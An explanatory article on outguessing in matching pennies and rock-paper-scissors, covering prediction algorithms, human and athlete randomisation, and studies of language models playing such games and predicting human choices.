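An outguessing machine can combine all the rules that predict a player's next choice of heads or tails from the last three. Three choices can form eight histories, and a rule assigns heads or tails to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The machine gives each rule a weight and cuts that weight by about 19% whenever the rule is wrong. Over 1,000 rounds, the combination makes at most about 53 more mistakes on average than the best rule. If the best rule is right 600 times, the combination is right at least about 547 times on average, and no one needs to know beforehand which rule will be best.

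In a short game, the guarantee can be worse than random guessing. Over 100 rounds, the program may make about 17 more mistakes than the best rule, so if that rule guesses correctly 60 times, the program is guaranteed only 43 correct guesses, fewer than the 50 expected by chance. The guarantee beats chance only after about 280 rounds if the best rule is right 60% of the time, and only after more than 2,500 if it is right 53.3% of the time. Real programs usually do better than this worst case, but the gap between 280 and 2,500 rounds helps explain why machines with a small edge need long games.

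Rules with a longer memory are also harder to learn. Each additional choice the rules use doubles ln N and so raises the bound by a factor of √2. For 1,000 rounds, the bound is 53 mistakes with three choices, 74 with four and 105 with five. Looking further back helps only if it reveals enough new structure to offset this increase.

A designer can use general knowledge about people to improve a machine's early guesses. Mother Jones reports that when the psychologist Louis Goodfellow asked people to make up five coin tosses, 78% began with heads. If players of matching pennies open the same way, a machine could gain an advantage by guessing heads first, before it has learned anything about the individual.

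### Language models as players

Researchers have recently tested large language models as outguessers. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models from Google and OpenAI play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents. They compared the models' results with those of 411 people who had played the same opponents.

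Some of these opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the other side's previous move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat these opponents more often than people did, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. People who had found it won about as often as the models. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, got worse as the game went on. Neither people nor models did better than chance against the most complicated rule.

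Wang and colleagues then used an AI system to search for short programs that reproduced each group's choices. The program that fitted people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The program for the two Gemini models kept a separate set of these counts for each possible previous move by the opponent, giving nine numbers instead of three, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept 27. The language models thus behaved more like context predictors with a longer memory. Wang's team treat these programs as hypotheses, since a different process could produce the same choices.

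Other opponents in the study were themselves outguessing machines, which tracked patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the next one. Both people and models mostly won less often against these opponents, and none of the fitted programs accounted for the opponent predicting the player in return.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reasoning more directly, using rock-paper-scissors opponents programmed to think zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and it did better as the opponents thought further ahead, while people did slightly worse. In a second game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 and people earned about the same when they played the employee against an algorithm that anticipated their reactions.

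A player can earn more in these games without predicting its opponent well. Sohail and colleagues told three older models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, and all three earned more. But only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, while DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Without the instruction, DeepSeek had shirked almost every time, which an adaptive employer could easily punish. With it, DeepSeek chose to work 40% of the time, and it probably gained mainly by becoming less predictable.

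All these opponents were programs, and a program that follows one rule 90% of the time is much easier to predict than a person. The tests show that current models can quickly find and use patterns. A result comparable to SEER's 5,218 wins would require the models to play many rounds against people.

### Why a fair coin is enough

A player who flips a fair coin for every move can't lose to any of these machines on average. The next flip is heads with probability one half, even if the machine has a record of everything the player has ever done, including their use of the coin. The defence fails only if the machine can detect or influence how the coin lands, or if the player overrules a flip that doesn't look random enough.

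Coin flips can look predictable in hindsight. Over 1,000 flips, each of the eight possible three-flip histories comes up about 125 times, and by luck either heads or tails will follow it slightly more often. There are 256 rules for predicting the next flip from the last three, and the best of them, picked after the game, will have been right about 536 times on average. That is slightly better than SEER did against people, but the same rule will be right only about half the time on the next 1,000 flips.

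To guard against this mistake, Pavlovic and colleagues describe a test that a pattern passes only if using it makes the record shorter to write down. The probability that a given method saves m bits on fair coin flips is below 2^(1−m), so it would save seven bits less than one time in 64. A rule that is right 536 times in 1,000 saves about four bits, but stating which of the 256 rules it is takes eight bits, so the total description gets longer and the pattern fails.

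Pavlovic and colleagues also point out that defence can be easier than attack. A player with the right device can easily randomise their own moves, but recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

Language models need a randomizing device as much as people do. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) asked six models to choose between two options with stated probabilities, and none did so reliably without a random-number generator. In ordinary matching pennies, the models that reasoned before answering nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Google's Gemma 4 did this in all 1,440 of its replies as the matcher, so an opponent who knew the order of the options would have won every time.

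Foster also raised the matcher's prize for one side. In one version, the matcher earns $80 for matching on the first side, $20 for matching on the second and $10 for failing to match, while the mismatcher earns $20 for a mismatch and $10 for a match. In equilibrium the matcher still plays each side half the time, because any other mix would make one side more profitable for the mismatcher. All six models chose the $80 side at least 95% of the time, much like the human subjects in an earlier experiment. A mismatcher who expects this can play the other side every round and earn close to $20 a round instead of the equilibrium $15, leaving the matcher with about $10 instead of the equilibrium $18.75.

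A random-number tool brought the models close to the probabilities Foster told them to use. But when they had to choose their own strategy in the game, most remained exploitable even with the tool.

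## Do people stay predictable when an opponent adapts?

People have a reason to break predictable habits that lose them money or points. Economists and psychologists have tested how well they do this in games against other people and against programs that learn, and have looked for the same habits in professional athletes. People seem to be good at dropping simple habits that an opponent is exploiting, but bad at dropping complicated ones.

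### Games between people

In *Learning Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game* (1994), Mookherjee and Sopher had two groups of ten pairs play matching pennies repeatedly. Only one group received information about their opponents' past choices and payoffs. Choices in the group without this information depended on players' own past payoffs from heads and tails, while choices in the informed group were considerably closer to independent coin flips.

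A player who can't see the opponent's moves has little information except which side has been winning. Favouring that side is sensible, but an opponent who knows the player's past results can predict it. A player who sees the opponent's record may also realise that the opponent is looking for patterns in the player's own record. The experiment had only 20 people in each group, so it is better evidence that information matters than of how random a typical person's choices can become.

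Matching pennies may also be an unusually easy game to play unpredictably. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1997), people played games with four or six moves to choose from, and they departed substantially from equilibrium. In the model that fitted best, players favoured moves that had paid more on average.

### Balanced moves and predictable reactions

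A player can use every move about equally often and still react to wins and losses in a predictable way. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students in Hangzhou play 300 rounds for money in groups of six. A computer paired the players in each group at random every round, and each player saw both moves after the round. A loss earned nothing, a tie earned one point, and a win earned between 1.1 and 100 points, depending on the group.

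On average, players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. These shares look nearly random, since each would be a third in equilibrium. But winners were much more likely to repeat their move than to switch to either of the others. When a win paid at least two points, losers most often switched to the move that would have beaten their opponent. For example, a player whose rock had just lost to paper tended to play scissors next. This is a version of win-stay, lose-shift, in which people repeat a choice that worked and change one that failed.

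Scissors is a good reply if the winner plays paper again. But players had only a one-in-five chance of meeting the same opponent in the next round, so they were mostly reacting to someone they no longer faced.

These reactions also affected whole groups. A group playing slightly too much rock tended to shift to too much paper, then too much scissors, then back to rock, completing a cycle every 32 to 56 rounds on average. Wang, Xu and Zhou could predict the speed of the cycles from players' measured reactions to wins, ties and losses, but not from how often players followed one move with another. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) cautions that this model only describes behaviour, and that the reactions may come from a more basic learning process.

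Suppose, for example, that a rock-paper-scissors player repeats a winning move half the time and, after a loss, switches half the time to the move that would have beaten the opponent. In both cases the other two moves are equally likely, and after a tie all three are. An opponent who remembers the last round can exploit this pattern, but one who only counts moves can't, because the rules treat all three moves alike and the player uses each a third of the time in the long run.

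| Player's last round | Player's most likely next move | Opponent's best reply | Opponent wins | Tie | Opponent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| won with rock | rock (50%) | paper | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| lost with rock | scissors (50%) | rock | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| tied with rock | any (33% each) | any | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Let t be the share of rounds that end in a tie. A quarter of the rounds that follow a win or a loss are ties, and so are a third of the rounds that follow a tie. Therefore

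t = (1 − t)/4 + t/3,

which gives t = 3/11. The opponent wins (1/2)(8/11) + (1/3)(3/11) = 5/11 of all rounds, or 45%, and loses 3/11, or 27%. Over 300 rounds, the opponent finishes about 55 wins ahead of a player whose overall record looks perfectly balanced.

Wang, Xu and Zhou calculate that some rules of this kind could earn players about 10% more than equilibrium play when a win pays far more than a tie. The extra money comes from fewer ties, and the calculation assumes everyone in the group follows the same rule. An outsider who recognised the rule could still exploit it.

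### Programs that exploit habits

Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, tested what happens when an opponent systematically punishes a player's reactions, which nobody did in the Hangzhou games. They had 192 students each play 300 rounds against one of eight programs. Each program counted one type of pattern in the student's moves and used the counts to outguess the student. The students knew nothing about their opponent's strategy.

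| What the program counted | Counts in memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How the student's next move related to one earlier move | 3 | Students beat both programs |
| Patterns that depended on one fact about the last round | 9 | Students beat one program and roughly broke even with two |
| Patterns that depended on two facts about recent rounds | 27 | All three programs beat the students |

Of the 47 students who faced the simplest programs, 39 finished ahead. These programs always played the best reply to the move they predicted, so a student who worked out the prediction could anticipate the reply and beat it, as Shannon did with his machine. Against the two most successful programs, 38 of 46 students finished behind.

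One of the programs with nine counts could detect and exploit win-stay, lose-shift, yet it gained almost nothing on average. People may well show this habit when nobody exploits it, but a single opponent who tries to exploit it won't necessarily profit.

Brockbank and Vul had earlier measured the same patterns in games between people and calculated how much an ideal opponent could win by exploiting each one. The calculated leads were roughly 40 to 90 wins, but the programs' actual average results ranged from about 50 wins behind to 50 ahead. The patterns ranked in nearly the same order on both measures (the correlation was 0.96), so those that were strongest between people were also the hardest for people to break. The calculations from the earlier games greatly overstated how much an opponent would win, partly because they were idealised and partly because people changed their play.

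It is less clear why people did not break out of the complicated patterns. They may not remember enough of the game, or they may be unable to work out how to use what they remember. Brockbank and Vul suggest distinguishing between these explanations by keeping the program's strategy visible on the screen. The students probably didn't lose motivation, since they reported trying about equally hard against all eight programs. People have a similar limit when they look for patterns in an opponent's moves. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* notes that they readily exploit an opponent who always plays rock after paper but struggle to detect more complex sequences.

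An algorithm can also detect a pattern without profiting much from it. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout had people play repeatedly against two standard learning algorithms. The algorithms were more sensitive than people to exploitable play but responded too weakly to earn more. Tian and colleagues' program similarly won less than it could have, because it did not always bet on the likelier move.

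### Learning to exploit the algorithm

People can sometimes use an algorithm's adaptation against it. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) had 681 people, most of them on the internet, play 40 rounds against one of five learning algorithms. The person and the algorithm each ran a firm and chose how much of the same product to sell. The price was 109 minus the total quantity, but never below zero, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each firm sells 36 units and earns 1,296 per round. Unlike in matching pennies, one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

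One algorithm assumed that the person would sell the same quantity q as in the last round and chose its most profitable reply, (108 − q)/2, with some random variation. A person who sold 54 units every round would push the algorithm down to about 27 and earn 1,458 per round, while the algorithm would earn 729.

One player found something better, a cycle of four quantities. Without the random variation, it works like this:

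| Person sells | Algorithm sells | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player flooded the market, taking a small loss in one round and driving the algorithm out in the next. The average profit is 1,520 per round, just below the 1,522 of the best possible cycle. The player commented "tried to trick him" on one game and "tricked him" on another.

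Economists call this strategic teaching, which means giving up some profit now to influence what an opponent will do later. Few players were this inventive, but many learned the simpler tactic of selling a lot in every round. Against this algorithm, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players did so. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit on average, and repeat players earned more. Most people chose whether to return, so some of this improvement may reflect who came back.

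A second algorithm based its prediction on all of the player's earlier choices, and players needed more time to steer it. The only algorithm they could not exploit made no predictions and copied whichever firm's quantity had earned more in the last round. When the price is above cost, the firm that sells more earns more, so the algorithm kept copying large quantities and both firms' profits fell. Players earned less than half as much against it as against the two that predicted their quantities, and even the best player didn't reach the equilibrium profit.

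The two predicting algorithms were easy to exploit because they responded predictably to the person's choices. They were also very simple, and a better program might have noticed the four-step cycle. But people's success isn't limited to the market game, since Dürsch and colleagues mention an experiment by Coricelli in which people also exploited a learning algorithm in games where one side's gain was the other's loss.

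### Professional athletes

Unlike students, professional athletes have years of practice at being unpredictable and a lot of money at stake. Brockbank and Vul cite research by Walker and Wooders on tennis serves and by Palacios-Huerta on football penalties as evidence that professionals can make highly random choices.

A tennis player who wins more points by serving to the receiver's left than to the right should serve left more often, until the receiver adjusts and the advantage disappears. In equilibrium, serves in both directions therefore win equally often. Top players' serves fit this prediction in Walker and Wooders's data, but the players switched direction too often for their serves to be random, as people do when they try to imitate coin flips.

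This habit may lose them very few points. Suppose guessing the direction correctly raises the receiver's chance of winning the point by ten percentage points. Guessing right 55% of the time instead of 50% would then raise the receiver's overall chance of winning the point by only half a percentage point.

Equal win rates can hide a pattern that the receiver has not noticed, as a balanced record in matching pennies can. Unequal win rates are also hard to detect in a short record. If a server wins 65% of points and sends 75 serves to each side, luck typically makes the two win rates differ by about eight percentage points. A researcher needs about 1,400 serves to each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points.

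Gauriot, Page and Wooders later analysed nearly half a million tennis serves. Men's win rates were very close to equal across serve directions, women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer to game theory's prediction of equal rates than lower-ranked ones.

Penalty kicks allow a more direct comparison with equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 of them from professional matches. Kickers have a natural side, which is easier to hit with their stronger foot. The table shows how often they scored.

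| | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims at weaker side | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker aims at natural side | 93% | 70% |

Let k be the probability that the kicker aims at the weaker side. The goalkeeper can't gain by favouring either side if

58k + 93(1 − k) = 95k + 70(1 − k),

which gives k = 23/60, or 38%. Kickers actually aimed there 40% of the time. The same calculation for goalkeepers gives 42%, which is also how often they dived to that side.

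This close match describes professionals as a group, and combining different players' records can mislead. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose also found play consistent with equilibrium in 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues, and their analysis focused on differences between players. Suppose one kicker scores 90% of the time on both sides and aims left 70% of the time, while another scores 70% on both sides and aims left 30% of the time. Neither could gain by changing sides. But if they take equally many penalties, their combined record shows 84% success on the left and 76% on the right, which wrongly suggests that both should aim left more often.

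Palacios-Huerta also found that players' successive choices were independent. Independence is easier to achieve in penalties than in tennis, because a kicker may wait weeks for the next penalty and then face a different goalkeeper. The records are also short. If a kicker switched sides 60% of the time, a standard test on 30 kicks would detect the pattern less than one time in five.

Professionals' skill may not carry over to unfamiliar games. Levitt, List and Reiley reported in 2010 that professional players departed from equilibrium in laboratory games. Professionals have both long experience and high stakes, so their results can't show how much each matters. The ranking differences in tennis suggest that skill at the game itself helps.

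### People compared with language models

Language models have now played against the same adaptive opponents as people. In a 2026 study, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared people and four models at rock-paper-scissors. They took their human data from Brockbank and Vul's *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), which includes games against the eight programs the students played in 2021.

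People won less often against the two hardest programs than they would have by playing at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 avoided being exploited but did only slightly better than random play. They also won more often than people against the other six programs and improved faster. GPT OSS 120B, the smaller model, had the same trouble as people with the hardest programs.

The three stronger models could therefore track an opponent better than people could, whether the opponent followed a fixed rule or adapted. Every prompt gave the models a complete written record of the game so far, while people saw the result of each round and a running tally, and had to remember the rest. Some of the difference may come from this record instead of better reasoning, though an AI system dealing with a person in practice would often have such a record too.

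Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used Google's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes and revises code, to find programs describing each group's choices. Each program took the game so far and gave a probability for each possible next move. AlphaEvolve scored the programs on simplicity and on how well they predicted games not used to fit them, and repeatedly modified promising ones. The researchers then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best. AlphaEvolve's best program predicted human players' moves about as well as a neural network did, and clearly better than a standard model from behavioural economics.

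The programs fitted to the stronger models kept more detailed counts of the opponent's moves and also learned from moves they had not played. After rock lost to paper, such a program lowered its estimate of rock and raised its estimate of scissors, which would have won. The program fitted to people updated only its estimate of the move it had played.

The program fitted to people also predicted the language models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and those programs predicted people's moves less well than the program fitted to people. A language model is therefore an unreliable stand-in for a person in this game, even when their win rates look similar. Most people in the data played only one game, so the researchers fitted a single set of parameters to everyone. The result describes an average player, and the researchers expect experts to track an opponent in more sophisticated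 ways.

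## How well do current models predict single decisions?

In a repeated game, a model can learn a player's habits from earlier moves. When someone chooses once between two gambles, or makes a single move against a stranger, the model has no such record and must rely on what other people did in similar situations. Given enough data, current models predict how a group will split on such a choice about as well as anyone could. They are much less reliable at predicting what one particular person will choose, or how people will choose in tasks unlike those the models learned from.

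### Gambles described in numbers

Influential studies of risky choice used a few dozen pairs of gambles, and the largest dataset before 2021 had fewer than 300. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs and paid each participant according to one randomly selected choice. They trained models on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on the rest.

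In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth

V = u(x₁)p₁ + u(x₂)p₂ + …,

where each x is a possible payoff, p is its probability and u(x) is how much a person values that payoff. Prospect theory also lets people misjudge probabilities, so it replaces each p with a weight w(p). Economists usually choose the shapes of u and w themselves. Peterson's team instead had neural networks, programs that learn a formula from examples, find the shapes that fitted people's choices best. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose, an easier task than predicting each individual's choice.

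| Model | What it learns from the data | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How people value each payoff | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Also how they weigh each probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Also which of two versions of u and w to use for each pair | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Any link between the two gambles and the choice | 84.8% |

Expected utility achieves 90% of the unrestricted network's improvement over a baseline of 50%. The network predicts a few points better mainly because it can let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which expected utility and prospect theory rule out. The mixture of theories captures most of this effect in a form that researchers can interpret. The unrestricted network needed the large dataset to outperform theories designed by people, which predicted better when there was as little data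 as in earlier studies.

### Gambles described in words

People outside a laboratory rarely see exact probabilities. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) therefore examines 1,000 choices between gambles described to participants only in words. A program drew the payoffs and probabilities at random, and a language model turned them into sentences without numbers. About 31 people made each choice, and their bonus depended on the gamble they picked.

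In one pair, option A always pays 1, while option B pays 5 with a probability of 23% and 2 otherwise. Anyone who saw the numbers should choose B. But the descriptions present A as consistent, though unlikely to bring a surprisingly high reward, and B as a good choice for risk-takers who want a chance at a larger gain, so a cautious reader could reasonably choose A.

Marantz and Plonsky fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 900 of these choices and tested it on the other 100. With some extra training on numerical gambles, it predicted the majority's choice 88% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.0110, so its estimate of the share of people choosing an option was typically off by about ten percentage points. Much of that error is unavoidable, because when only 31 people make a choice, chance alone typically moves the result by seven to nine points for any split between 80-20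 and 50-50.

DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, predicted the majority choice more often, 92% of the time, but its squared error was higher, at 0.0162. With only 100 test choices, a four-point difference in accuracy could easily be luck. Squared error is more informative here because it also depends on how large a majority the model predicts.

Behavioural theory helped predict choices for numerical gambles but not for gambles described in words. The researchers used BEAST, a model in which people combine a gamble's average payoff with several kinds of biased mental simulation. When they had a language model extract BEAST-inspired features from the descriptions and used those features to predict choices, accuracy fell to 73%. On numerical gambles, a combination of BEAST and machine learning had a slightly lower squared error than fine-tuned GPT-4o (0.0094 against 0.0104), and both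 predicted the majority choice 89% of the time.

Some descriptions mentioned only a gamble's advantages or only its drawbacks, because the language model's instructions prohibited lying but allowed omissions. To predict these choices, a model has to account for how people react to slanted wording as well as to payoffs.

### Moves in one-shot games

Predicting a choice in a game also requires accounting for what each player expects the other to do. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) had a program generate 1,208 games in which two players each choose between two moves, with payoffs from 1 to 50 points. They kept only games with at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and removed some of the games in which one move is always better, which would otherwise have dominated the sample.

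Counting each player's side separately gives 2,416 decision problems. 4,673 people made 93,460 decisions, usually 20 each. They faced a new opponent every time and saw no results until the end, so the data record how people play a game they have not seen before.

The theories that Zhu's team tested combine level-k reasoning with random error. A player works out the expected value of moves A and B, given what they think the opponent will do, and chooses A with probability

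P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(V(A) − V(B)))).

The number η measures how reliably the player picks the move with the higher expected payoff. In the example from the experiment's instructions, move A earns 1 or 2 points depending on the opponent, and move B earns 3 or 4. For a level-1 player, the moves are worth an average of 1.5 and 3.5 points. This player picks B 73% of the time with η = 0.5 and 98% with η = 2.

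The researchers compared these theories with a neural network whose only input was the payoffs. They calculated the completeness scores by treating the network as the best possible predictor.

| Model | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 50-50 guess for every game | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Level 1 with random error and dislike of risk | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about the opponent's errors | 0.0182 | 86% |
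| Level-k with all settings adjusted to each game by a network | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.0073 | 100% |

The Nash equilibrium does far worse, with nearly twice the squared error of a 50-50 guess. Its completeness score is 24% on a measure of how closely predictions rise and fall with people's choices.

The network's accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the best any model could achieve. About 39 people made each decision, and in groups that small, chance alone produces an average squared error of roughly 0.004. A perfect model could therefore improve only a little on the network's 0.0073.

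Individual players are still hard to predict. The share choosing a given move typically differed from 50% by about 30 percentage points, so always predicting the more popular move would be right at most about 80% of the time.

The simple theories fall short mainly because they assume that people respond equally precisely in every game. When Zhu and colleagues let precision vary, they found that people respond more precisely when one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff, and less precisely when payoffs vary a lot or the game takes more steps of reasoning to solve. In a second experiment with 500 new games and about 1,000 new participants, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

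### Centaur, a model of many experiments

The models so far each handle one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They converted 160 psychology experiments into text, including every choice participants made. The dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning from rewards.

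They used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and named the result Centaur. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these to predict only what participants did, not the text of the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

Binz and colleagues measured accuracy by the probability a model gave to the response each person made. The table converts their scores into typical probabilities, calculated as geometric averages.

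| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choosing among three sources of reward | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions based on a law school test | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model. It also did better when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a task's cover story, and when a task offered three options instead of the two in Centaur's training data.

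The logic questions are a harder test because Psych-101 contains no experiments on logical reasoning. Centaur improved on Llama there, but on this measure it may have done no better than a blind guess. Questions on that law school test usually have five options, so spreading the probability evenly would give each one 20%.

In many of these experiments, people make a long series of choices, and Centaur receives all of a person's earlier choices as input when it predicts the next one. Part of its accuracy may therefore come from continuing the series, much as a context predictor does, while making little use of the instructions.

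Binz and colleagues also ran simulations in which Centaur saw only its own earlier choices, not a person's. In a task where people choose repeatedly between two sources of reward, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar option about as much as they did. In another task, it reproduced the mix of learning strategies found among participants. These results make it unlikely that Centaur predicts choices merely by copying a participant's earlier ones. But both tasks were in its training data, so the simulations don't show how it would behave in an unfamiliar experiment.

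Binz and colleagues conclude from Centaur's accuracy that it is a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence of similar mental processes. An experiment on other language models gives this objection some support. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) found that two versions of Qwen2.5 made almost identical choices in 144 one-shot games. They also looked for an internal signal of how strongly the payoffs favoured a move. After they controlled for the payoffs themselves, choices reliably tracked this signal only in the version trained to follow instructions. If two models can make the same choices for different reasons, their agreement on one set of tasks is weak evidence that they will agree on the next.

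### Simulating groups in new settings

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and Peterson's gambles. Each model had to predict how a group's answers would split. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability. If people split 80-20 on a question, predicting an even split misses by 30 percentage points, so a model that predicts 65-35 and misses by 15 scores about 50.

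The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. An even split is also a weak baseline, since common sense is often enough to guess which answer is more popular. The models did best on questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse on moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. They did worst on conspiracy beliefs, humour and a questionnaire about manipulative personality traits, where even the best models often scored below zero.

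All 45 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Scores rose with model size and correlated strongly with performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94 across eight models), so current models probably score higher. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes a model's answers too rational to match people's.

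Centaur scored only 8.5 on SimBench, about half the 16.6 scored by Meta's ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. This is a poor result for a model meant to predict behaviour across all kinds of experiments. Centaur may have done badly because it relies on a person's earlier choices, which SimBench doesn't supply. Another possible reason is that many SimBench questions are survey items, which differ from the laboratory tasks in Psych-101.

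### Training a model to be helpful

Developers first train a language model to continue text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then train it to give answers that people approve of, often using a reward model, which predicts which outputs human raters prefer. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a model that has had this second stage of training.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether the second stage makes a model better or worse at predicting people. It compared 120 base models with their helpfulness-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. For each decision, the model received the rules and the history so far and assigned probabilities to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". The better model was the one whose probabilities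 correlated more strongly with what people did.

They then repeated the comparison on the one-shot games from Zhu's team and the verbal gambles from Marantz and Plonsky. The table shows the number of pairs in which each version did better. It leaves out pairs that gave unusable answers and pairs in which both models predicted poorly.

| Task | Base model better | Helpfulness-trained model better |
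|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to believe a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with two moves each | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Verbal gambles | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds but lost most of the comparisons on single decisions. In bargaining, the trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but the base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base version's correlation with people's choices was typically 0.36 higher in bargaining and 0.43 higher in negotiation, but only 0.11 higher in the repeated two-move games.

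Shapira's team argue that training makes models describe how people should behave instead of how they do. In a common form of this training, the best a model can do is to give each output a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the output's reward and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose that a base model gives a 40% chance that someone will reject a mean offer out of spite and a 60% chance that they will accept. If accepting earns a reward that is higher by 2β, the odds of acceptance rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the predicted chance of rejection falls to 8%. Raters may well disapprove of spite, but people who receive mean offers still act on it.

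In a one-shot game, people have no earlier move to retaliate against and no reputation to protect, so their actual choices more often match the approved answer. The trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. In these games, the equilibrium had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that base models, which learn only to continue text, may simply be better at continuing a player's record. That would help only from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from using the history or from modelling the opponent, but they ruled out some simpler explanations. Base models still won by about five to one when both versions received the same prompt format, and telling the models to predict what a human would do did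 not close the gap.

SimBench shows a similar trade-off on questions without repeated play. Across 13 pairs of models, the second stage of training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed and lowered them where people were most divided. The benefit disappeared when disagreement reached the equivalent of a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question. Training that concentrates a model's probability on one good answer improves its predictions only when most people give that answer.

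### Instructions based on a theory

A suitable prompt can restore some of the missing variety. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate players who reason to different depths. They started with a game in which each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Someone who expects the opponent to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

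Manning and Horton wrote prompts describing different levels of this reasoning, then used fewer than 200 human choices to find the mixture of prompts whose answers matched best. They also tried prompts with no basis in theory, such as instructions to act like various historical figures. Some of these matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others. They compare this to telling a model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9, which might reproduce how people share $20 but makes no sense when there is only $5 to share.

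To test the theory-based mixture, the researchers defined 883,320 new games with different amounts, bonuses and rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the prompts, 1.48 times as much as a standard model of players who reason to different depths did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did.

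Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold for the whole collection. But every game in it is a variant of the same original, and the ratios don't measure the predictions' absolute accuracy. For example, if plain GPT-4o gave the right answer a 10% probability, the improved version would give it about 15%.

### Predicting one particular person

Telling a model a few facts about someone may not help it much. Hu and colleagues asked the five best models to simulate specific groups, such as people of a certain age or religion, and the models scored one to five points lower than when they simulated the general population. Scores fell most for groups defined by how religious they were. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing questions on which groups differed most, but those are also the questions on which knowing someone's group should help most.

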